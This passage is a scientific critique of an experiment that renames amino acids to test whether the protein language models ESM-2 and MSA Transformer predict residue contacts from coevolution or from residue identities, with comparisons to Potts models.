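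However, this control changes two things at once. Renaming is consistent, so every lysine becomes the same new residue, while random substitution is neither consistent nor chemically similar. Replacing each residue independently with a chemically similar one would show whether similarity alone is enough. The table already shows that consistency alone is not enough, since random renaming is also consistent and destroys the predictions.

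The results for similar residues also show that ESM-2 doesn't depend on memorising exact sequences. The renamed version of ubiquitin, a small protein, differs from the natural one at 64 of 76 positions, but ESM-2 kept about two thirds of its predicted contacts. Protein G, another small protein, is an exception, with an overlap of only 0.071 under the same kind of renaming.

### Are the renamed sequences simply unfamiliar?

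The model may lose contacts because a randomly renamed sequence is unlike anything in its training data, and models often fail on such inputs. Batra and Keluskar measured unfamiliarity by how much the average log probability of the residues fell after renaming. This measure correlated strongly with the loss of contacts (rank correlation −0.70).

They argue that unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. With random renaming, the log probability stops falling after about six amino acids are renamed, while overlap drops from 0.354 to 0.015. With renaming among similar residues, the log probability keeps falling but overlap stays above 0.65.

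The levelling off is weak evidence. Once a sequence contains almost no patterns the model has learned, its average log probability may have little further to fall, even if the last few are still disappearing. The result for similar residues is more convincing, because it shows that a sequence can be improbable overall and still yield most of its contacts.

But ESM-2 may still have to recognise a family or a motif before it can retrieve the contacts. Related proteins often differ by swaps between similar amino acids, and the researchers defined their groups using BLOSUM62, which measures such swaps. Renaming lysine as arginine therefore produces something like a distant relative of the original protein, while renaming it as phenylalanine produces a sequence that resembles no family. If ESM-2 relies on recognising families or motifs, it should succeed in the first case and fail in the second,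 as it mostly did.

### What the test excludes

Batra and Keluskar conclude that contact prediction in these models depends on residue identities rather than on extracting column statistics directly. They call this "alphabet anchoring". Their results support the conclusion, but the conclusion is also compatible with stored coevolution.

A program could store 20,000 Potts models, one for each protein family, and return the contacts of whichever family matches an input sequence. It would rely entirely on coevolution but still fail the test, because a sequence with randomly renamed amino acids doesn't match any family. ESM-2's input is a single sequence, which has no column statistics from which to calculate contacts. Any coevolution it uses must come from its parameters, which it learned with the usual amino acid names.

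The comparison with Potts models is also uneven. The researchers refitted the Potts model to the renamed alignment but kept ESM-2's original parameters. The equivalent for ESM-2 would be to rename the amino acids throughout its training data and retrain it. They say that such a model might pass the test, but their argument for Potts models implies that it would. Before training, a transformer has no information about which amino acid is which, and the masked loss depends only on the patterns in which they occur. If the initial vectors were reassigned to match the new names, training would go through the same steps and produce the same contacts.

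The test also gives no evidence against the model having learned the physics of folding. Random renaming replaces charged residues with water-repelling ones throughout the protein, so the renamed chain would almost certainly not fold into the original shape, and even a perfect simulation of folding would not predict the original contacts. The accuracy results have the same problem. Batra and Keluskar report that ESM-2's precision on ubiquitin, over a restricted set of pairs, fell from 0.737 to 0.053 after renaming, but they compared the predictions with the structure of natural ubiquitin, which the renamed sequence probably wouldn't have.

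The test is most informative for MSA Transformer, which takes the whole alignment as input. Renaming the amino acids preserved all the coevolution, and a Potts model fitted to the same alignments predicted the same contacts as before in all 136 comparisons. MSA Transformer kept only 14.7% of its predictions, so it can't be calculating contacts from column statistics alone. That is still about seven times the fraction expected by chance for proteins of this length, which suggests that it gets some of its contacts from correlations between columns, regardless of how the amino acids are labelled. This mixed result agrees with Rao's shuffling experiments.
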